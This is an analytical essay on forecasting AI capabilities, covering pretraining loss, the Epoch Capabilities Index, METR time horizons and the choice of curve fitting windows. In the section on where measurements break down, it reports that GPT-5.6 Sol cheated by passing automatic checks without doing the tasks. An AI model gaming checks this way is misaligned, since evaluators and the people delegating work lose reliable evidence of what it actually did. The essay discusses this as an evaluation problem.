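Pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and the models of 2026. Zvi points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a loss similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

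Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the series for METR. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, a date chosen to suit the data. Choosing the date this way has problems common to curve fitting in general. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out OpenAI's newest internal model, so the steeper line does not depend on a system that nobody outside the company can use.

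Anthropic released its own curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows loss falling over time at both companies. Jared Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic and led the 2020 study that made scaling laws widely known, considers loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

### Extending the old slope to November 2026

A forecaster who, in February 2026, extended the previous years' slope of 0.022 a year by nine months would have predicted a fall in log-perplexity of about 0.017. On Cotra and Denain's steeper line, it fell by about 0.117. The forecast would have been too high by 0.10, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At the old pace, a fall of 0.117 takes a little over five years, so the forecaster would have expected log-perplexity to reach its November 2026 level around the middle of 2031.

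The size of the error depends on where the line starts. Starting at GPT-4's 0.91 and applying the same slope would have given a forecast of 0.83 for November 2026. OpenAI's models are below 0.80, and one is at about 0.76, so the error is between 0.03 and 0.07. This error is smaller partly by luck, because the slope implied an improvement of 0.06 by the end of 2025 that, judging by GPT-5.2, had mostly not happened.

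A forecaster with only the first two points would have erred the other way. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so the fall of 0.08 between them took at most about fifteen months, a rate of at least 0.06 a year. Extending that rate from GPT-4 gives 0.68 or lower by November 2026. The slope of 0.022 averages a quick fall and a long flat stretch, so it describes neither well.

OpenAI's turn to smaller, cheaper models explains part of the flat stretch, because the scaling law predicts a higher loss for a smaller model unless better data or methods make up for it. Loss did drop with GPT-4.5, the big model of the period. Releases reflect what a company decided to sell as well as what it could have trained, so to forecast the frontier, it makes more sense to follow the lowest loss reached by each date than to fit a line through every release. Some of the improvement then appears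 in early 2025, with GPT-4.5, and the break in 2026 looks less abrupt.

The new slope also cannot continue for long. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year from 0.76, it would reach zero in under five years, and the model would then predict every token with certainty. The curve has to flatten before it reaches the lowest achievable loss, and Pachocki says nobody knows what that is for OpenAI's code.

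The floor also affects how large the recent improvement looks. If the floor were 0.6, the avoidable part of the loss would have fallen from 0.31 for GPT-4 to 0.16 for the model at 0.76. With DeepMind's exponents, which may not hold for code, this reduction is equivalent to roughly 80 times more compute. If the floor were 0.3, the same fall in log-perplexity would be equivalent to about six times more. Pachocki expects that, close to the floor, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

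### Whether the acceleration is real

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on AI trends, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured loss. Zvi, who reports the suspicion, doubts it but does not rule it out.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test data as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI held out from training. According to Zvi, OpenAI admits that there is not much of it, so a few unusual files can shift the average. But every model predicts the same files, so much of that error should cancel when one model is compared with another.

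The kind of text used in the test is a more serious worry. If OpenAI put more code, or code more like its own, into its 2026 training data, the loss on this test would fall faster than the loss on other writing. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as the sort of unglamorous choice that improves pretraining. Pachocki accepts a version of this point for early models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on such different data that their loss on code is a poor guide to their general ability, so he starts the series at GPT-3.5. He chose code because OpenAI relies on this measure most today.

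Patel and Han (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP. Because the training data varied, they did not consider loss on a fixed dataset a fair comparison, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks and accepted noisier results. Better data reduced the compute needed for the same performance 12-fold, and better model design reduced it 3.7-fold. They warn that the data effect may be smaller in large models, which have capacity to spare for low-quality text. If the effect carries over to the frontier even in part, training data changed the most between OpenAI's models, and changes in training data are what make results on a fixed test hardest to interpret.

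Losses are also hard to compare between models that use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and changed to o200k with GPT-4o. Zvi passes on a concern that the published figures may not correct for this change. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text contains. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.91 on a file of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer cuts the file into 950 longer tokens and the model predicts the file exactly as well as before, the total stays the same but the loss rises to 910/950, or 0.96, which makes the model look worse.

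This kind of error would hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it could help explain why the years before 2026 look flat. It could not produce the steep fall after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Dividing the total by the file's length in bytes removes the problem, because that length doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Suleyman suggests that developers report this figure, called bits per byte, when comparing models across companies.

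Microsoft's result is the best outside evidence that the low scores are real. MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so its score of 0.819 is directly comparable to OpenAI's scores, and it is close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Assuming Microsoft did not train on OpenAI's code, a model can score that low without having seen anything from the same codebase. However, this is only one model, and it does not reach the range below 0.80, where scores fell most steeply. Anthropic's curve supports the general direction, but one company's loss on its own data cannot confirm the exact slope of another company's curve.

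Cotra and Denain call the acceleration very striking and discuss how to interpret it and what other data would help. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. With that chart, a forecaster could tell whether the 2026 models lie on the old scaling law, but further along because OpenAI used more compute, or below it because the training recipe improved. Future loss depends on how quickly OpenAI can add chips in the first case, and on whether it can repeat the improvement in the second. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, but he doesn't say how much each contributed.

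Some of these disputes matter more than others. A tokenizer change and a flat commercial period both make the old slope too shallow, and correcting for them would reduce the factor of seven without removing the fall in 2026. The fall itself would be misleading only if there had been a change in how closely the training data resemble the test. Testing on a second held-out set of ordinary prose would largely settle whether this happened.

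### What reasoning models add

Loss also doesn't measure most of what post-training contributes. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capabilities but does not lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of an existing file, so a model that could solve a problem by working on it for ten minutes has no chance to do so.

A forecast based on pretraining loss alone would have predicted very little progress at OpenAI from 2023 to late 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, yet base-model loss had hardly changed even by GPT-5.2, a few months later. Zvi concludes that OpenAI's progress in this period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning.

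Because pretraining loss is measured before post-training, it will also overstate the progress users notice if pretraining improves sharply while gains from reinforcement learning slow down. Loss is most useful for comparing models whose post-training is similar, and that has not been true of OpenAI's models since GPT-4.

### From smooth loss to uneven abilities

A forecast of loss is not enough to establish what a model can do, partly because of arithmetic. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each step fails independently, the probability of completing the task is the product of the 20 steps' success probabilities.

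| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

A modest gain in per-step accuracy, from 90% to 97%, can turn a multi-step task that the model usually fails into one that it completes more often than not. A user who sees only finished tasks would say that the ability appeared suddenly. The effect grows with the length of the task. A model has an even chance of getting through between six and seven steps at 90% accuracy per step, and 69 steps at 99%.

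A mistake in a real task doesn't always cause failure, because the model can notice it and go back. If a model fixed half of its errors, a success rate of 90% per step would in effect become 95%, and it would complete the 20-step task 36% of the time instead of 12%. Learning to check its work could thus triple the model's success rate on that task with no change in how well it predicts text.

Loss also averages over every token, and most tokens in a file are easy to predict or unimportant. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a program works, and the probability a model gives to the right one rises from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only about 0.002, or roughly five weeks of progress at the old rate of 0.022 a year. Predicting commas better could lower the loss by the same amount and have no practical effect.

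Multiple-choice tests complicate the projection further, because loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct answer, while the score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong ones. A model that gives the correct answer a 40% probability gets the question right if the other three options have 30%, 20% and 10%, but gets it wrong if one of them has 50%.

Researchers have argued about how to describe such jumps. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. The next year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. If an arithmetic test gives credit only when every digit is correct, scores stay near zero and then rise sharply, much as in the 20-step example.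 When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

Schaeffer's group was right about many of the tests, but that is of limited help to forecasters, because employers and attackers care about whether the program runs, and partial credit is often worth nothing to them. In a LessWrong discussion of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, one commenter complains that a straight line on an abstract graph is of little use without knowing the perplexity at which a model can restructure a codebase by itself. The smooth measure becomes useful once someone has worked out how it relates to the outcome that matters, but a new ability has no past cases from which to work that out.

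Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its performance on one narrow skill, solving short programming problems. It used models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict the success rate on groups of problems from HumanEval. The predictions were mostly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. They worked because the small models already solved some of the problems, so OpenAI could extrapolate from their results. OpenAI's GPT-4 report also describes a test called Hindsight Neglect, on which earlier models had got worse as they grew, a trend that GPT-4 reversed.

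The thresholds in Pachocki's account are different, because he matched abilities to losses afterwards. He writes that it was not at all clear in advance that the abilities would appear at these values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said more bluntly in a comment Zvi quotes that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Zvi also questions whether lower loss caused the mathematical results. Training data, reinforcement learning and tools were all improving in the same months, so almost any measure of progress would have reached a new level just before the breakthrough.

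Pachocki nevertheless expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. A developer would get from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months at the 2026 pace, or around three years at the earlier pace. He says he does not know what the abilities will be, and that OpenAI may not yet be testing for them.

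## Measuring past jumps on a common scale

Measuring the full difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including what post-training added, requires testing the finished models. An ordinary benchmark rarely suits both.

In Epoch AI's mathematics results, the GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a hard high-school competition. GPT-5 scored 91% on the mock competition and 27% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. No model can beat GPT-4 by more than 8 points on GSM8K, but GPT-5 beat it by 90 on the mock competition. Neither figure measures the jump, because GPT-4 was already near the maximum score on the first test and near zero on the second.

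Forecasters get around this with scales that combine many tests. The two main ones are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score, and METR's time horizon.

### How the ECI works

The ECI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

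For the mock competition, a difficulty of 138 and a slope of 0.3 roughly match Epoch AI's early data. These are round numbers for illustration, not Epoch AI's own estimates. With these values, the formula gives the following scores.

| Model | ECI in the early data | Score from the formula | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 132.4 | 16% | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 136.2 | 37% | 22% |
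| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | 37% | 38% |
| o3 | 144.3 | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 149.6 | 97% | 91% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 have almost the same ECI but very different scores on individual benchmarks. A single number can't show that one model is better at mathematics and the other at something else.

The formula can also convert a score into a capability. A score of 84% implies a capability of 138 + ln(0.84/0.16)/0.3, or about 143.5. Epoch AI doesn't know the difficulties and slopes, so it estimates them together with the capabilities, choosing the values that best fit all the results. This is possible because some models took more than one test. GPT-4 took both GSM8K and the mock competition, and GPT-5 took both the mock competition and FrontierMath, so the mock competition links GSM8K to FrontierMath. The early edition used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks.

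The curve is flat near the top, so a gain of a few percentage points there corresponds to a large gain in ECI. With a slope of 0.3, going from 50% to 75% takes about 3.7 points of ECI, and so does going from 97% to 99%.

The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It refits all the scores when new results arrive, so a model's ECI can change even if nobody has retested it. For example, o3 was 5.8 points below GPT-5 in the early edition and 2.9 points below in the September 2026 data. Some test results come from developers, who may report their best ones or train their models to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

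### How METR computes a time horizon

METR wanted to cover an even wider range of models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it combined three sets of tasks and ranked the tasks by how long they take a person (Second Thoughts, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*).

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used 170 tasks, mostly in software. The 66 shortest take between 1 and 30 seconds, and one of them asks which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven research problems take about eight hours each. METR timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, in more than 800 attempts that came to 2,529 hours. It then gave the tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

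chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The exponent β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same kind of logistic curve as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

Suppose a model completes 8 of 10 tasks that take people 15 minutes, 5 of 10 that take an hour, and 2 of 10 that take four hours. A curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 passes through all three results. The 50% horizon is an hour and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

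In METR's 2025 results, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, but the gap can be much larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for the model, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. A curve through those two points falls so gradually that it implies a 43% chance of success on an eight-hour task.

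In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, partly because they would have needed different software to use tools. The earliest generational jumps have therefore been measured only on the old suite.

### How large the jumps were

| Step | Time between releases | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
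| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about a year | – | about 2 to 9 seconds (4x), original suite |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | nearly 3 years | – | 9 seconds to 5.5 minutes (36x), original suite |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 126 to 150 (+24) | 3.5 to 214 minutes (61x), enlarged suite |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 13 months | 150 to 167 (+17) | – |

Astra's gain over GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-5's gain over GPT-4, but it took less than half the time. The ECI rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

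Measurement error probably doesn't account for that difference. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130, so the step to GPT-5 was between 20 and 29 points, or 8 to 12 a year. The strongest models of summer 2026 have intervals of about plus or minus three points. If Astra's is similar, its step was between 14 and 20 points, or 13 to 19 a year.

The choice of models to compare matters as much as the error. GPT-4.5 has an ECI of 137.6, so if OpenAI had released it as GPT-5, the jump from GPT-4 would have been 11 points instead of 24. The actual GPT-5 was only 2.5 points above o3-pro, which had come out two months earlier. That small gap fits the testers' view of GPT-5 as an incremental improvement.

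Before Astra, the leading models of 2026 were too close to rank with confidence. Claude Fable 5 had an ECI of 162.5, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, Claude Opus 5 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1. These gaps are much smaller than the error on any one score.

Time horizons are less stable than the table suggests. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on the original suite, 25 times GPT-4's, but on the enlarged suite it was 61 times GPT-4's. The ratio grew because GPT-4's estimate fell while GPT-5's rose, although METR found that the new estimates were generally within the error bars of the old ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also mentions a modelling correction that lowered some recent horizons by up to a fifth. The figure of 214 minutes predates that correction.

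When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it said that a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 should have multiplied the horizon by 27. This agrees well with METR's original suite, which Epoch AI had at the time, but not with the enlarged one, where a doubling takes only about four points.

### Where the measurements break down

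A time horizon is reliable only if the suite includes enough tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). That interval spans nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee thinks the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

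METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and reported in February that the new version was nearly saturated. It gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March. A forecaster comparing GPT-5 with the best models of 2026 had a point estimate for GPT-5 but only a minimum for the newer models.

The shape of the fitted curve can also distort the 50% horizon. Gregory Lewis reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about a quarter. Failures on easy tasks can therefore raise a model's score, because they flatten the curve so that it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

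With GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest problem was cheating, meaning that the model passed the automatic check without doing the work. METR estimated Sol's horizon at 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours under an intermediate rule. These estimates range from slightly shorter than Opus 4.6's horizon to more than 20 times as long. The two models' ECI values are six points apart, which by the five-point rule suggests a horizon of about 28 hours for Sol.

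No scoring rule fully solves this. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate what the model can do. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not use. Leaving the attempt out would be fair only if models cheated equally often on tasks they could and could not do honestly, but they seem more likely to cheat when they are stuck. For someone who wants to delegate work to the model, counting cheated attempts as failures is the most useful rule, because cheated work is useless to them. A forecaster at least has to apply the same rule to the models at both ends of a jump.

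Harnesses can matter just as much. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. In a formula like the ECI's with a slope of 0.3, those scores correspond to capabilities 21 points apart, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and Astra. The actual ECI would move much less because it combines many tests. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, while results from the adapted one are closer to what a developer's best product can do.

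### Witkin's criticism of METR's tasks and timings

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace human workers. He has two main objections. The first is that the tasks are unrealistic, which he supports with METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A program marks every task, so the tasks need clear answers and leave little room for judgement. No task involves other agents, few involve scarce resources, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake. His second objection is that METR's results depend on a very small and biased sample of its own peers.

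METR's 2025 paper, which came before his essay, partly addresses the point about realism. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 factors that make real work "messy", such as a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. The exponential trend also appeared on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects, where the doubling time was shorter. These experiments make it less likely that the growth is limited to tidy tasks, but they don't rule it out, because even METR's messiest tasks were graded by a program.

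The complaint about the sample is harder to answer. METR's timings for the longer tasks come from 558 attempts, of which 286 succeeded, an average of fewer than three successful timings for each of the 104 tasks. The timings also depend heavily on who does the task. When METR compared contractors with the regular maintainers of its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the same problems. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The models' results matched the horizons METR would have expected from the contractors' times.

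An error of this kind changes the size of a jump if it grows with task length, but not if it is proportionally the same for every task. If every timing is five times too long, the horizons of GPT-4 and GPT-5 should both be a fifth as long, and GPT-5's is still 61 times GPT-4's. But suppose contractors take twice as long as an expert on a three-minute task and ten times as long on a four-hour one, because knowing the codebase helps more on bigger jobs. The jump in expert time would then be about 12x, not 61x. METR's experiments looked for large differences in trend, but a few timings per task can't show how the error varies with length.

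Witkin is therefore right that a 12-hour horizon does not mean a model can do 12 hours of someone's job. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds gaps of more than 30-fold between METR-style estimates and the lengths of tasks models complete inside OpenAI and Google. But his claim that the chart contains almost nothing of substance goes too far, because models that do well on it also tend to have a high ECI, which comes mostly from other tests.

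### METR's longer tasks

METR released a new task suite in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, which means the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with eightfold if it doubles every four months.

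The longer tasks should help with saturation, and the open-ended ones address part of Witkin's complaint. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

Human timings are also harder to get for longer tasks. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, so three people attempting one month-long task would need about 500 hours, a fifth of all the human time behind the 2025 paper. Testers who want many such tasks will have to estimate some of the lengths. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes an appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people, another on diagnosing problems with the time horizon, and robustness checks on its results. Checks that vary the estimated task lengths and the treatment of cheating are the most useful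 to a forecaster, because a systematic error in either could change the doubling time without making the trend look less smooth.

### Whether equal numbers mean equal progress

Even with perfect measurements, a forecaster who wants to say that one jump was as large as another needs a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement. Temperature has a scale with equal units, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. The existing measures can usually show which model is better, but not by how much.

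Lewis's argument against time horizons starts with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which have horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to the horizon, the step between them was larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5, which Lewis considers absurd for a minor version update. By the same reasoning, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times larger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The two jumps were almost the same size when measured in doublings of the horizon, at about six and five.

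Lewis prefers to count doublings of the time horizon, because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task. An adult without the training might need weeks for a problem that a doctoral student in mathematics solves quickly, but few people would conclude that the student is thousands of times better at mathematics. On this view, horizons grow exponentially because of how human working time relates to difficulty, and AI ability itself may be improving at a steady rate. On METR's suite, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points of tasks completed.

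The ECI avoids these huge numbers, but Lewis argues that its units come from the formula used to convert scores. With the logistic curve, going from 50% to 75% on a test counts about as much as going from 97% to 99%. If Epoch AI had used the normal distribution instead, the second step would count only about two-thirds as much as the first. Both curves can fit benchmark data well, so the data can't establish which is right. Pretraining loss has a natural zero and exact units, but Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it.

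He also worries that the tests change along with the models. Researchers design benchmarks to separate the models of their day, and many newer ones test the multi-step reasoning that reasoning models excel at. He finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's suite has a similar break where it switches from very short tasks to longer ones. The speed-up that both scales show in 2024 could therefore be partly a shared artefact of the tests, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

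Epoch AI, by contrast, holds that a 10-point gain on its index should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and that a steeper slope means faster progress. It accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. It also looked for the 2024 speed-up in other measures and found it in time horizons and a set of mathematics tests, but not in WeirdML, a single machine-learning benchmark. Lewis thinks this pattern fits his explanation, since WeirdML separates models less sharply than most newer tests, but he calls his case far from conclusive.

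METR's 2025 paper has some evidence against a large effect from the seam. When Kwa and colleagues left out the very short tasks, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period since 2019. Lewis says that a different curve would change the fine detail of the ECI but not its broad shape.

His objection is strongest against forecasts that depend on two jumps being the same size, such as Aschenbrenner's second leap from preschooler to high-schooler. It is weaker against a forecast that GPT-6 Astra's successor will reach an ECI of 175 by some date, because anyone can check that without deciding how much capability a point represents. If five points of ECI always correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a straight line on the index and an exponential curve in hours are the same prediction. The predictions differ only if that relationship changes, as it seems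 to have done when METR enlarged its suite, or if the forecaster fits curves to the two scales that are not equivalent in this way.

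## Choosing the curve and the years to fit

Before extending a series of past scores, a forecaster must choose which years to include and what kind of curve to fit. The choice of years alone changed the forecast for time horizons in 2026 more than fivefold.

### Three windows for METR's time horizon

When METR recalculated its time horizons in January 2026, it published doubling times for three periods, or fitting windows. The 50% horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024. The newest model in the data was Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes. To extend the trend from there, a forecaster calculates

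horizon = 320 minutes × 2^(days elapsed / doubling time)

By 31 December 2026, 402 days will have passed, which is about two doublings at the slowest rate and four and a half at the fastest. The table gives the projections in hours for that date and for the dates of three measurements.

| Date | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Opus 4.6: about 12 (5 to 66) |
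| 31 March 2026 | 8 | 10 | 14 | Claude Mythos Preview: at least 16 |
| 3 September 2026 | 14 | 24 | 49 | GPT-6 Astra: about a working week |
| 31 December 2026 | 22 | 45 | 124 | none yet |

The figure for Astra comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report by The Information on METR's November update. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra passed the slowest projection's year-end value almost four months early. It landed between the other two projections, closer to the faster one. The earlier measurements were less informative, because the interval for Opus 4.6 includes all three projections and METR considers any value above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

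METR measured Astra on its new, longer tasks, so the comparison with Opus 4.5 mixes results from two task suites. The November update's doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) also lies between the two faster rates. At that rate, 40 hours in September would grow to about 85 hours at the end of the year.

The starting point adds almost as much uncertainty as the choice of window. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, which put Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Extrapolating from the ends of that interval at the fastest doubling time gives 63 and 242 hours by the end of the year. Revising the tasks also changes the forecast, because METR's original suite gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, which would have led to 29 hours instead of 45.

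Ajeya Cotra faced this choice in January 2026, when she made her predictions for the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She knew the recent trend might be faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. By March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. She had given the recent data some weight, but far less than a forecaster who used only data since 2024 would have.

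Fitting data from as far back as 2019 caused a similar miss on a different measure, the time horizon of models that must answer without writing out any reasoning. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an earlier study, Think Fast, used data from 2019 to April 2026, and its median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra's horizon is probably already between 15 and 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because Astra solves so much of the task suite.

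However, a short window contains few models, so one unusual result can change the slope considerably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may come late and that METR may skip some releases.

The scale can also cause part of a bend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. When fitting its curve, METR assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the human working time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

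The recent speed-up remains despite this finding, and is probably sharper than it looks. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, doubling roughly every six months, mostly in the easy range. From o1 to Opus 4.5, in the harder range, the doubling time was less than four months. Correcting for difficulty would make progress before 2025 look slower and leave later progress largely unchanged.

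### The same projection with the ECI

The ECI's recent trend is close to a straight line, so forecasting it doesn't require a doubling time. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 1.07 years later. Epoch AI's estimates of the recent rate range from 14 to 15.5 points a year. Adding that growth to GPT-5's score gives a forecast of 165 to 167 for September 2026. Using the rate from before April 2024, about 8 points a year, gives 159. Epoch AI's score for Astra was 167.

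A forecast using the older rate would have been about eight points too low, which is seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Using the average rate from GPT-4 to GPT-5, 10 points a year, would have given 161, which is only slightly better. That average combined a slow period before reasoning models with a fast one after they appeared, and only the fast rate continued.

Epoch AI's refitting of the index can also change the score that a forecast is trying to predict. For example, o3's score changed between editions by the equivalent of more than two months of progress. A forecast above 150 lies outside the range between the two models that fix the scale, so the forecaster should state which edition will be used to judge it. The difference between 165 and 167 is too small to distinguish a rate of 14 points a year from one of 15.5, but 159 is outside any plausible error for Astra.

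### Candidate curves and withheld data

The forecaster fits a curve to the scores from a chosen window of years, then extends that curve to predict later scores. In these formulas, y is the score, t is time and the other letters are constants the forecaster estimates.

| Curve | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | the same gain every year |
| Line with a break | two lines with different slopes | a lasting change of pace at one date |
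| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | a gain that grows steadily, if c is positive |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(T − t) | growth without limit as t approaches T |
| S-curve | y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | slower growth after date m, towards a ceiling K |

A hyperbola is more extreme than an exponential. If a = 0, y doubles each time half of the remaining period passes. With two years left until T, the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses such curves to model AI systems that speed up AI research, but assumes that some limit will stop the real process before T. A hyperbola could still describe the early part well, and that part could include a very large rise in capability if the limit is many orders of magnitude away.

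Curves with more constants can fit past data more closely, including the noise, so a close fit doesn't show that a curve forecasts well. Forecasters test each curve by fitting it to all but the latest data, then comparing its predictions with the data they left out.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a combined mathematics index and WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the earliest part of each series and measured how far each missed the later results. It then added observations one at a time, refitting and retesting the curves after each, until the data ran out. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. To check that frequent releases were not making progress look faster, Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with daily values interpolated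 between record-setting models.

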